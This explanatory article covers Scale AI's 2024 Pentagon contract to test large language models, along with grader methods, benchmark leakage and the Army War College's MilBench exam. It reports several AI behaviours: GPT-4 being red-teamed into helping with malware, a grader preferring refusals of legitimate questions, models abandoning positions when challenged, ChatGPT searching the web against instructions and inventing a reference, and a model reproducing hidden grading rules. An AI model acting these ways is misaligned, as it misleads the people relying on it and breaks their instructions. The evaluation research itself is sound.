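# Scale AI's 2024 Pentagon contract to test large language models

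## What the Pentagon bought, and why

On 20 February 2024 the San Francisco company Scale AI announced that it would build a way for the US Department of Defense (DoD) to test large language models. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes answers to written prompts; ChatGPT runs on one. The DoD, also called the Department of War since September 2025, had by then collected more than 180 ideas for using LLMs but had no settled method for deciding which models were good enough for which job.

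Scale's customer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the DoD's adoption of AI. The office began work in June 2022, according to a DoD statement that MilitarySpot reprinted, and it absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). Scale dates from May 2016, according to *Scale Ai*, a profile in HigherGov's commercial database of federal contractors. It mainly prepares data, for instance by labelling images and text, for organizations that train AI systems. In the announcement, Scale said the companies that trust it include OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic.

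Scale AI promised the CDAO a framework for "test and evaluation", the military's formal process for checking whether a system works, is safe and suits its purpose. The company would write benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models) based on the DoD's own uses and add them to its existing testing platform. It would create evaluation sets for public-sector work, and the DoD would consider the scores alongside users' comments on the models. Scale also promised "real-time feedback for warfighters" but did not explain the phrase. Its one example of a military task was organizing the findings from after-action reports, which units write after an exercise or operation. The test results would help the office identify models that gave accurate, relevant answers in DoD terminology, including models for classified networks.

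Almost everything public about these terms comes from Scale. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing and evaluating large language models*, which drew on a statement Scale gave only to that outlet, added that the contract would last one year. Demarest (2024), writing for the trade site C4ISRNET, noted that the announcement did not include a dollar value. Neither report quotes a Pentagon official on the deal. Scale's announcement doesn't quote one either, and it refers to a partnership and never to a contract.

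Scale called the testing method it had published in the summer of 2023 the industry's first comprehensive one for LLMs, which is an advertising claim. It also wrote that the DoD had adopted the method, but this may describe only the deal itself, since hiring a company to develop a framework does not make that company's method department policy.

### Why a language model is hard to test

Software that sorts things into categories is fairly simple to test. DefenseScoop gave the example of a program that labels pictures as dogs, cats or neither. The tester trains the program on millions of pictures but holds back a varied portion. The program then labels the held-back pictures, and the tester compares its labels with the correct ones, known as the "ground truth". If it mislabels 30 of 1,000 pictures, its failure rate is 3%. The tester can also examine the mislabeled pictures to learn where the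 program is likely to fail in use.

An LLM's answers are harder to score. DefenseScoop explained that a model might give five answers to the same question that are all broadly accurate but differ in meaning because of their sentence structure. For example, two officers could summarize the same twenty after-action reports well, using different words and a different order. A third summary could read just as smoothly but omit the one finding that mattered. A computer that checked for matching words against a single reference summary might mark down one of the good summaries and pass the bad one.

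Two days after Scale's announcement, Captain Manuel Xavier Lugo of the US Navy, who led the DoD's study of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), gave a more everyday example. Some staff wanted a tool to summarize their email so they wouldn't have to read all of it. Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'* (2024) reported Lugo's remark that this was attractive until the summary left out the one message telling you to be at a meeting with your boss. Such a summary contains no false statements, so a test that looked only for those would miss the failure.

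Scale planned to supply a substitute for the missing ground truth. People with military knowledge would write and review questions with reference answers, which would be kept apart from the models as a "holdout dataset".

### Task Force Lima

The demand for such tests came out of an inquiry that had begun six months earlier. On 10 August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO, with Lugo in command, to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" the use of generative AI across the DoD. Hicks's memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set five objectives. The task force was to

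- speed up promising projects;
- draw scattered research and development efforts into one community;
- evaluate solutions across every side of military organization, from doctrine and training to facilities and policy;
- teach responsible use;
- coordinate the DoD's dealings with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and industry.

CDAO's (2023) launch notice for Task Force Lima invited submissions from across the DoD and the wider federal government, and by November 2023 Lugo's core team of about 15 had some 180 proposed uses. DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases* lists a few examples that Hicks gave reporters: debugging software, speeding up the assessment of battle damage, and summarizing texts from open and classified sources in a way that a reader could verify. Hicks also told them that most commercial LLM systems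 were not yet mature enough to comply with the DoD's ethical principles for AI. In February 2024 Lugo estimated that roughly 60% of the requests were only for a chatbot. By late March, MeriTalk reported, the team had close to 230 proposals and had sorted them by the capability each needed.

Sorting them this way mattered because the task force planned to set an acceptability criterion for each use or group of uses, meaning a level of performance that a model had to reach in a given capability such as summarization. A maturity scale would then show which models reached it. Lugo compared this to self-driving cars, which may be mature enough for some road conditions but not for others. Under this scheme, a model could be fit to answer questions about personnel policy but unfit to summarize intelligence.

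The scheme cannot work without measurements, which the Scale contract seems to have been meant to provide. Lugo's team had listed new test-and-evaluation frameworks among the products it owed the CDAO's leadership. It had also received more than 120 responses to a public request for information on generative AI and its technical obstacles, and Lugo said that a more formal solicitation would follow. Scale announced its deal about three months later. The timing is consistent with the contract having come from that solicitation, but neither Scale nor the press reports on the award link the two, and it is unclear whether other companies competed for the work.

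The DoD closed the task force on 11 December 2024. Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, released the executive summary of its final report that day and announced a successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which moved the emphasis from studying generative AI to fielding it. AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell* reported that the cell had $100 million to start with and 15 areas of use to work on. It would test technologies in quick experiments, judge whether they worked and whether anyone used them, and buy the successful ones at scale. The CDAO ran the cell and brought in industry through the Defense Innovation Unit, the DoD's technology accelerator. The cell survived the change of administration in January 2025 at least for a time, since an organization chart from mid-February (CDAO, 2025) still lists its director.

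The task force's closing report, CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, found widespread opportunities for generative AI in both operations and administration, but said pilot projects were already having trouble growing. Computing power and technical talent were short, and procurement rules written for hardware hindered continuous testing. The report named several technical problems that limited where the DoD could deploy generative AI, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), a lack of explainability, security vulnerabilities and "limited test and evaluation techniques". It recommended placing test teams inside the pilot projects and having the CDAO, with help from the Pentagon's operational test office, keep watching for new testing methods and adopt them.

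That was nearly ten months after Scale's announcement. The DoD clearly did not regard the problem of weak testing methods as solved, and the summary does not mention Scale or a framework in progress. But the line is not a verdict on Scale's work. A one-year contract that began around the announcement would still have had about two months to run, and weak testing methods were a problem for everyone who used LLMs, military or civilian.

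### What kind of contract it was

The nearly $250 million mentioned in Demarest's report on the 2024 deal is the value of a contract Scale won in 2022, not the price of the testing work.

In February 2021 the JAIC asked for bids from companies that could test and evaluate AI. It planned to sign several blanket purchase agreements under a ceiling of more than $249 million, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Edwards (2021) reported that it expected to sign 15 to 25. The JAIC eventually announced agreements worth up to $15 million each with 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses.

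The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explains in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that a blanket purchase agreement fixes terms and prices for future purchases. It is not a contract in the strict sense, and the government spends money only when an agency places an order. Scale's own web page *Contracts* describes the 2022 agreement in the same way. The $249 million was therefore the most that the government could spend through the whole arrangement. An even split among the 79 vendors would come to about $3 million each, but several vendors advertised the full sum. Scale AI announced its selection under a "$249 million-ceiling" agreement at the end of January 2022, and Intelligence Community News (2022) lists CrowdAI and Veritone announcing the same figure within about a week. DataRobot (2022) followed on 10 February.

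The CDAO probably didn't use the 2022 agreement to pay for the 2024 testing. The agreement would have been a natural choice, since the CDAO promotes it to DoD offices as a source of vetted vendors for independent testing at every stage of an AI system's life. But HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073 Blanket Purchase Agreement*, a copy of the federal record for Scale's agreement, lists $0 in orders since January 2022. The government last modified the entry in April 2025, more than a year after Scale's announcement, so an order from early 2024 ought to appear. This is fairly good evidence, though commercial copies of federal data can have gaps.

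The most likely alternative is an "other transaction agreement". Congress lets the DoD use these for research, prototypes and follow-on production, mostly outside the ordinary federal procurement rules, partly to attract companies that do not usually sell to the government. Harris (2025) wrote in *From Prototype to Production*, a September post on Scale's website, that the company had worked with the CDAO on "a series of prototype agreements" over the previous two and a half years. That period starts in early 2023 and covers the whole testing contract. Harris was announcing a larger production agreement of the same legal type. The Pentagon later raised that agreement's ceiling from $100 million to $500 million.

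Harris did not say which projects the prototypes were, though, and the testing framework was not Scale's only business with the office. *Scale Public Sector* (2025), Scale AI's review of its 2024 work, also describes a partnership with the CDAO to prepare the DoD's data for AI, and the prototype agreements could have covered that instead. The review labels a cyber-defense project for another DoD agency as a prototype other transaction agreement, but does not label the testing framework that way. Scale's contracts page also lists other contracting routes, including an online marketplace where DoD buyers can make an award from a vetted video pitch without holding a new competition.

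If the testing contract was an other transaction agreement, the lack of public detail is less surprising. GAO has warned that these agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency, and its *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the DoD does not track critical information about them. They are not generally secret, however. Federal Compass' *Defense Award* lists the cyber-defense project with a number, a date in November 2024 and a ceiling of $1.3 million. That award was for different work for a different agency, so it is a poor guide to what the CDAO paid for its tests. Scale published neither a contract number nor a contract type in February 2024, and without them an outsider cannot confidently match the testing work to any entry in the spending databases, so its price and legal form remain unknown.

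## How the tests were to be built and scored

Under Scale's plan for the CDAO, people would first write test questions, and in the final step, fielded models would raise an alarm when they were used on subjects they had not been tested on. DefenseScoop described the steps in February 2024, before Scale had carried them out, so they are known only as a plan. The description does not include a scoring rule. The best guide to the scoring is a general method Scale published in 2023, though no public source confirms how much of it Scale used for the CDAO.

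### The planned steps

DoD insiders would write the prompts and reference answers for the holdout datasets, which would go through several layers of review until each answer was as good as one could expect from a person in the military. The datasets would cover topics such as world knowledge and truthfulness, and the team would refine them repeatedly.

Expert review does not guarantee correct answers. Scale helped build a well-known public test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), in a similar way, with two rounds of expert review for very hard academic questions. The research organization FutureHouse later compared the chemistry and biology answers with published literature and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the experts had spent only a few minutes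 on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Scale then ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%, according to an update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025).

A team at Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions on the exam (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). The team passed 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, which suggests that some right answers had been marked wrong on the original. Questions about military staff work should be easier to check than questions chosen because the best models failed them, but an officer's correct answer can become wrong when doctrine changes.

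The finished questions also have to stay secret. A model trained on a test question and its answer can repeat the answer without being able to do the task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured this on 20 public benchmarks by letting four openly released models keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of one set of programming problems. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, the model's average score fell from 85 to 69, and it dropped from first to last among the four. The correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those problems without recalling the answers, but two of the other models lost less than two points under the same rule.

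*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls such leaks nearly inevitable for public tests and lists private datasets, run by a trusted third party, as one remedy. The CDAO plan took roughly this approach. Private questions can still leak, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers if the model runs only there. Hiding the scoring rules doesn't guarantee protection either. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that on 9 of 63 tasks in a coding test, the output of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to include rules that were only in the hidden grading scripts.

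Scale would next test existing models on the datasets and record the results on model cards, short documents stating what a model is suited for, how it was tested and how it scored. A card can be no more specific than the test questions, and a good average score can hide a rare but serious omission. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity* that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice, so a card may also describe a version that is no longer in use.

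Officials wanted to automate as much of this as possible, to get a baseline idea of where each new model would do well and where it would start to fail. A computer can score multiple-choice answers by itself, but scoring a written summary without a person requires an LLM grader, a language model that scores other models' answers. Any systematic error in the grader would affect every card.

In the last step, fielded models were to alert CDAO officials when they began to leave the domains that Scale had tested. DefenseScoop did not explain the mechanism. Scale AI's *Test and Evaluation Vision*, a general statement from 2023, describes a similar process for business customers, in which software reviews all of a model's responses, or a rolling sample, and passes unusual ones to a human expert. Problem cases then go into future tests.

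"Unusual" is hard to define for an LLM. A picture of a truck is clearly outside the domain of a program that sorts pictures of dogs and cats, but LLMs train on such broad text that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is blurry, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes. The CDAO could instead count any input unlike its own test questions as unusual, but an alarm for unfamiliar subjects would not catch the mistakes models make on familiar ones.

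### Letting one model grade another

The method that Scale AI said the DoD had adopted is presumably the one Slack, Wang and colleagues set out for the company in *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023). They sorted the uses of LLMs into ten categories, from classification to mathematics. Summarizing after-action reports would fall under "information retrieval", where the main criteria are synthesis and faithfulness to the source text.

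Scale's solution was to use an LLM grader for the easy cases and people for the rest, because human judges are slow and expensive and LLM graders are cheap but make mistakes. To find the easy cases, the tester shows the grader two answers to the same prompt and asks which one people would prefer. The tester asks this ten times, with a setting that lets the verdict vary, and puts each answer first in five of the rounds because LLM graders often favor an answer for its position.

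The tester then calculates the entropy of the votes, a measure of how divided they are:

W = −Σ r log r

Here r is, in turn, the share of votes for one answer, for the other and for neither. With natural logarithms, a 9–1 split gives −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 0.33. A person judges the pair if the result is above a threshold, which Slack and colleagues recommend setting at 0.3.

| Votes | Entropy (W) | Who decides at a threshold of 0.3 |
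|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 | The LLM grader |
| 9–1 | 0.33 | A person |
| 8–2 | 0.50 | A person |
| 5–5 | 0.69 | A person |

A single dissenting vote is enough to exceed the threshold, so under this formula the grader's verdict counts only if it is unanimous. (The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but base 2 leads to the same rule.) A grader that always picks whichever answer comes first would split its votes 5–5, so the pair would go to a person.

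This protection against position bias is a strength of the method. Norman and colleagues tested 21 graders in 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. Two of the graders, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts every time but strongly favored one position, so a tester who repeated the question in only one order would have thought them reliable.

Swapping the order of the texts does not catch a mistake that the grader makes in both orders. The method assumes that a consistent verdict is probably correct, which is a weak assumption. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes an experiment in which 53 participants from a graduate computer science course put exam questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. The consistency of a model's answers only weakly predicted whether they were correct. On one set of difficult science questions,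 when the full-size GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. Scale's rule may do better, because comparing two texts is a different task from answering science questions and unanimity is a stricter standard than 80% agreement.

The threshold is also hard to reuse for a different kind of work. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes a newer version of the same idea, in which a stronger LLM grades the uncertain cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which summarizes the approach, advises testers to set the threshold on their own examples. It also reports that the grader's confidence was almost useless for spotting its errors on prose that had no reference answer, scoring 0.518 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scale derived its 0.3 threshold from general prompts, so the CDAO would have had to check it on military ones. The reference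 answers written by DoD insiders would have helped by giving the grader something to compare each answer with.

### How often the grader agreed with people

Slack and colleagues tried the method on models from 2023, now long out of date. In their most demanding test, GPT-4 answered 900 prompts and human experts rewrote its answers. Three annotators decided by consensus which version was better, and GPT-4 then graded the same pairs. About 300 pairs fell below the threshold of 0.3, so the grader decided them alone, and it agreed with people on about 78% of them. Without a threshold, agreement was about 65%. Unanimous votes were therefore more reliable than divided ones.

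These figures probably leave out ties. The paper's table for this test shows agreement on 450 of the 900 pairs, or 50%. The figure rises to 66%, close to the reported 65%, only when the 250 pairs listed as ties are removed.

Raw agreement also makes graders look better than they are, because two judges who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is how often the two judges agreed and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If chance would produce 50% agreement, Scale's 78% becomes a kappa of 0.56. Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used test of graders, corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48.

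Graders have improved since 2023. On JudgeBench, where each comparison has an objectively correct verdict, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), 0.61 for its GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and 0.88 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But rankings shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so a grader that does well on one public test may do badly on military text.

Slack and colleagues also reported about 90% agreement with people for the whole system, using about 65% of the annotation time that people would need to judge everything. Much of that 90% comes from the way they counted. People judged the roughly 600 pairs above the threshold, and the calculation treats every one of those judgments as correct. Adding 78% of the other 300 gives 834 out of 900, or 93%, which is close to the reported figure. If the researchers had replaced GPT-4 with a coin toss on those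 300 pairs, the total would still have been about 83%. The 78% is therefore the better measure of the grader. (The paper's introduction gives less favorable totals, 86% agreement with up to 20% of the work automated, which do not match its results section.)

The method worked much better when one answer was clearly superior. In a comparison of Meta's Llama 2 70B with the much smaller Falcon 7B, the system reached nearly 100% agreement while people judged only 10% of the data. A Pentagon office choosing between leading models would more often face close comparisons, as in the GPT-4 test.

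Some of the grader's confident mistakes followed a pattern. When Llama refused a question on ethical grounds and Falcon answered it, GPT-4 tended to favor the refusal, while people much preferred the answer. One of these questions asked for the signs and symptoms of starvation. GPT-4 also accepted false statements about events that happened after its training data ended. Both errors could matter in a military test, because soldiers have legitimate questions about weapons and injuries that a cautious model might refuse, and much staff work concerns recent events. Scale AI wrote in 2023 that the right balance between helpfulness and caution might be very different for a children's homework chatbot and a model for military planning. A grader with the wrong balance could reach a unanimous but wrong verdict, which no person would review.

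### Whether the grader favored its own answers

GPT-4 had written one answer in each pair, so Slack and colleagues checked whether it favored its own work. The grader agreed with people 54% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer and 76% of the time when they preferred the human rewrite. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was considerably biased toward its own answers.

In the figures as printed, GPT-4 agreed with people less often when they liked its own answers than when they preferred the rewrite. A grader that favored its own answers would show the opposite pattern. Anthropic's Claude 2.0, which had written neither answer, showed almost the same gap, with 50% and 70%, so authorship is probably not the explanation.

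The table may also be mislabeled. It lists 290 pairs in which people preferred GPT-4's answer when GPT-4 was the grader, but 250 when Claude was. People's preferences should not depend on which model graded the pairs afterwards. The rows may instead sort the pairs by the grader's choice. People would then have agreed with only 54% of GPT-4's votes for its own answers, which would fit the conclusion better, but Claude's similar figures would still need explaining.

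*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) later used a stricter test, which counts a grader as biased only if the grader favors its own inferior answer more than an equally inferior answer from another model. By this standard, about 90% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments came from graders' uncertainty on hard questions, though some bias remained. Scale's experiment did not include this comparison.

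Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that graders did not favor their own responses when they did not know who had produced them. Labeling a response as the grader's own raised its score, even when the label was false. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted when graders scored answers against a list of criteria, and that it was stronger when they recognized their own output. The evidence is mixed, but as a precaution a tester can easily remove model names from the answers and use a grader from a different developer.

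### Red teaming

Scale's 2023 method also includes red teaming, which means trying to make a model behave badly to find its weaknesses. Neither Scale's announcement nor DefenseScoop's account mentions red teaming for the CDAO, so it is unclear whether the contract covered it.

In the experiment, testers tried to get GPT-4 to help with malicious software. Slack and colleagues compared an automated scanner called Garak, 14 generalists with wide red-teaming experience, and 27 experts in information security and computer science. They split the experts into two groups and showed one group examples of earlier successful attempts.

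The generalists reported success in about 80% of their attempts, compared with 46% for the experts who saw no examples. The experts who saw examples did better than the other experts, and succeeded 52% of the time even on tasks without an example. Garak had the lowest success rate, although it counted any response containing computer code as a success. The experts' successes involved more severe harm on average than the generalists' did, whether or not the experts had seen examples.

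The human testers rated their own success and the severity of the harm, so the groups may have applied different standards. Testers also flagged 59% of the generalists' successful attempts as needing a specialist to judge the harm fully, which makes the 80% figure less certain. The generalists may have been better at getting past GPT-4's safeguards, or quicker to call a response harmful. Scale would have needed independent specialists to rate every group's results to distinguish between these explanations.

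## What is known of the results, and how the Pentagon tests models now

Little is public about the results of Scale's work for the CDAO. In August 2026, two and a half years after the announcement, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) mentioned the contract in one sentence, listing it with medical, financial and legal tests as an example of benchmarking by experts in a field. The paper reported no scores, datasets or model cards from Scale's work.

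Boyce and colleagues wrote that the work was for classified internal applications. If so, the lack of published results is a poor guide to whether it succeeded. The test questions had to stay secret anyway, and a card showing where a model fails at military tasks would be useful to an adversary. Secrecy doesn't fully explain the lack of information, because the office could describe its scoring method without revealing the questions. But an abandoned project, a successful one that stayed inside the Pentagon, and a contract that the CDAO quietly renewed would all look much the same from outside.

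### The Pentagon's own guidance

The CDAO also has its own test guidelines, dated April 2024, which are separate from the framework Scale had promised two months earlier. In *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, call the guidelines detailed but criticize them for lacking an active repository of benchmarks for military tasks. Even with guidelines on what to examine, a tester still needs questions and a way to score the answers.

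The article is undated, but it mentions the DoD's new name as recent, so Jensen and Atalan probably finished it in late 2025 or 2026. Scale's one-year contract should have ended by then. Scale had promised military test sets, so the two researchers either did not know of any or did not count sets that outsiders could not use.

Jensen and Atalan searched a popular preprint site and found that the number of studies of LLM benchmarks had grown from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2% concerned defense, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity. They proposed that CSIS convene universities, nonprofits, companies and government to build a shared "Defense Benchmarking Suite". The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* also recommends a repository coordinated by the CDAO.

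An open repository would be prone to the same leaks as other public tests, but outsiders cannot check private questions for errors. A repository could publish some questions and withhold the rest, though outsiders would still have to trust whoever held the hidden ones.

CSIS also wants "uplift studies", in which people do the same task with and without AI. These would measure whether the AI helps people do the task, which model scores don't. For example, a model might summarize reports well but save an officer no time if the officer has to check every line against the originals.

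The Pentagon's operational test office, which judges whether systems work in realistic conditions, also has a 2024 manual on AI. The manual requires government test data to be "independent of the contractor's training data", as quoted in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy lieutenant for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. Scale's holdout datasets had the same purpose.

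Courtney found that the military services nevertheless have no common standard of evidence. Each service's testers decide how large a sample they need, which statistical methods to accept and which attacks to try. If the Air Force approved an AI system that predicts when aircraft engines will need maintenance, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy would run its own evaluation from the start, with no obligation even to read the Air Force's results. Shared tests from the CDAO could reduce this duplication for general-purpose language models if the services agreed to accept the scores.

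### Four models take an officers' exam

The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, has published the kind of detail about its language model tests that is missing for Scale's. In a pilot called MilBench, the college gave four commercial models its own oral exam.

Students take this exam after their core courses. Examiners choose three questions from a list of 12 that students have seen in advance. The student gives a five-minute answer to each and then faces ten minutes of further questions that can go in any direction. The examiners grade three categories: integration of ideas from different courses, strategic thinking, and communication. A student needs at least a B in every category to pass.

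In February and March 2026, three faculty panels examined OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and xAI's Grok 4.2. The eight examiners, all volunteers, talked with the models in voice mode. Each model received the same opening prompt and no course materials. The panels asked two or three questions from the official list and then improvised, as they would with a student. Sessions lasted 15 minutes to an hour.

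Boyce and colleagues converted the letter grades to the college's grade-point scale, on which a B is 3.00, an A is 4.00 and an A+ is 4.33.

| Model | Average grade | Lowest and highest category grades | Number of category grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | 3.33–4.33 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | 2.67–3.67 | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |

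All four models passed on their combined grades, but ChatGPT's lowest category grade was a B-minus, which the college's rubric defines as unsatisfactory. A student who finished with a B-minus in any category would have failed, so the pilot's passing standard was slightly lower than the one the college applies to its officers.

Claude's lead over each of the others was statistically significant, with a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce such a gap. That figure probably overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats the grades as independent, but they came from only eight people, who graded several categories after the same conversation. Claude's top grades from all three panels are more persuasive. The other three models were too close to rank.

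The examiners also knew they were grading AI systems. One examiner, Nagl, was a coauthor of the article, and Claude mentioned him by name when a panel asked who was behind US counterinsurgency strategy in Iraq. Boyce and colleagues suggest that future examiners grade anonymous transcripts instead. This would remove some of the bias but would also lose the spoken delivery that the communication grade partly measures.

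The graders did not always agree with each other, or even with their own earlier grades. One examiner gave the models grades that averaged in the A range, then rated them below average to failing in a survey afterwards. Scale judged its LLM grader by how often it matched human experts, a measure that is only as reliable as the experts are consistent. Boyce and colleagues propose also having an LLM grade the transcripts, as a check on the panels.

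### What the conversations exposed

Under improvised questioning, all four models tended to give way when an examiner challenged them. When an examiner told Grok that its answers were becoming too operational for a discussion of strategy, it agreed at once. Claude conceded a planning error just as quickly. A test of single written answers, like the one DefenseScoop described for the CDAO, would probably miss this behavior.

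A model should concede a real error, so to measure the problem properly, examiners would also have to challenge correct answers and count how often the model abandoned them. A model that abandons correct answers when challenged would be a poor adviser to a commander already leaning toward a mistake.

ChatGPT searched the internet several times despite instructions not to use outside sources, which makes its grades harder to compare with a student's. It also made up a reference to the college's curriculum and described an outdated procedure for setting military requirements as current. Gemini confused the Army's operating concept with the one for the joint force. Errors like these are hard for anyone but a specialist to catch, which is a good argument for having military experts write the reference answers, as the CDAO planned.

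Answers from all the models got worse as the sessions went on, Gemini's the most. After 10 to 15 minutes, Gemini's voice became garbled and robotic. Part of the decline was an audio fault, which would not affect someone who types. The pilot had no written version of the exam, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from the voice software and how much from the length of the conversation.

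The exam measures command of strategic ideas more than judgment under pressure. Boyce and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for leaders to depend on them in high-stakes situations. The pilot also provides little evidence about routine staff work, such as summarizing after-action reports.

Its main advantage over Scale's work is that others can repeat it. The college has published the prompt, the grading forms, the examiner surveys and the code for the statistics.

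CSIS built a different kind of public test, the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark. It gives LLMs scenarios based on real international crises and assesses whether their responses lean toward escalation or cooperation. It cannot give a simple pass mark, because escalation is sometimes the better choice. But it can show an office that one model recommends force more readily than another, which an exam on strategic theory might not show.

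### GenAI.mil and the 30-day target

The DoD has put commercial models into general use without waiting for better tests. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a website that offers DoD staff a specialized version of Gemini. The following month he said Grok would be added, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In May 2026 the DoD announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). MilBench tested the commercial versions of Gemini and Grok, so its grades may not apply to the versions the DoD uses.

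Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 leaves little time for testing. It directs the CDAO to arrange with vendors to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying models. It says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Courtney says the services usually take three to six months, or longer, to authorize new software for their networks. The strategy sets up a board that can waive any requirement not set by law, which may shorten the wait. But authorization to run on a network does not show that a model is good at a particular job.

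Automated tests like the ones Scale promised would suit this schedule better than oral exams. MilBench needed three panels and about two months to examine four models. If the CDAO had a finished set of military questions and a reliable grader, it could in principle test a new model within days.

### What Congress has ordered

Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the DoD to create a cross-functional team to assess AI models. The head of the CDAO leads the team, and its members come from the military services, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Pentagon's technology offices. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) reproduces the text of the section.

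The team has to write a standard framework for assessing the models the DoD already uses, and guidelines for judging future ones. The framework must cover performance standards, test procedures, security rules, documentation of how a model was developed, and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, much as Task Force Lima had planned to set a separate standard for each kind of task.

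The law lets the DoD rely on assessments by other federal agencies but has no similar clause for assessments by private companies, though the team may add elements of its own.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The DoD sets up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | The DoD names lead organizations for different areas of AI use |
| 1 June 2027 | The team finishes the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | The DoD finishes assessing its major AI systems |
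| 30 June 2030 | The DoD chooses a successor to the team |
| 31 December 2030 | The team ends |

It is not publicly known whether the DoD met the June 2026 deadline. The law requires a briefing to the congressional defense committees within 30 days of each of the first four steps, but it does not require public notice, so the team may exist without having been announced.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, criticize the long timeline because developers release new models many times a year. They also note that Congress left important terms undefined, including "governance structures" and the risk of a use. Leaving them undefined lets the team adapt its standards but makes it hard for Congress to tell whether the team has done its job.

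Their most serious objection is to the definition of a "major" system. A system counts only if at least 500 DoD users rely on it each year and it affects an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm. Systems still in research or testing don't count. A powerful planning tool for a few dozen officers could therefore be exempt from the compulsory assessment, even if its mistakes would do far more harm than those of a chatbot with thousands of users. The framework is supposed to cover all models in current use, but Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear how far it would apply to smaller systems.

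The buying rules may also change before the framework exists. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the DoD and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes so they can adopt the most advanced models quickly. That period ended in early October, eight months before the framework is due. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes a dedicated AI test range for national security uses, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

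### Who is left to do the testing

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, officials told GAO for its report *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the division had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), drawing on the same audit, reported that CDAO officials thought the division was unlikely to hire more people during a reorganization. Other CDAO staff also had a part in testing, so the figure doesn't show how many people the CDAO has for evaluating language models.

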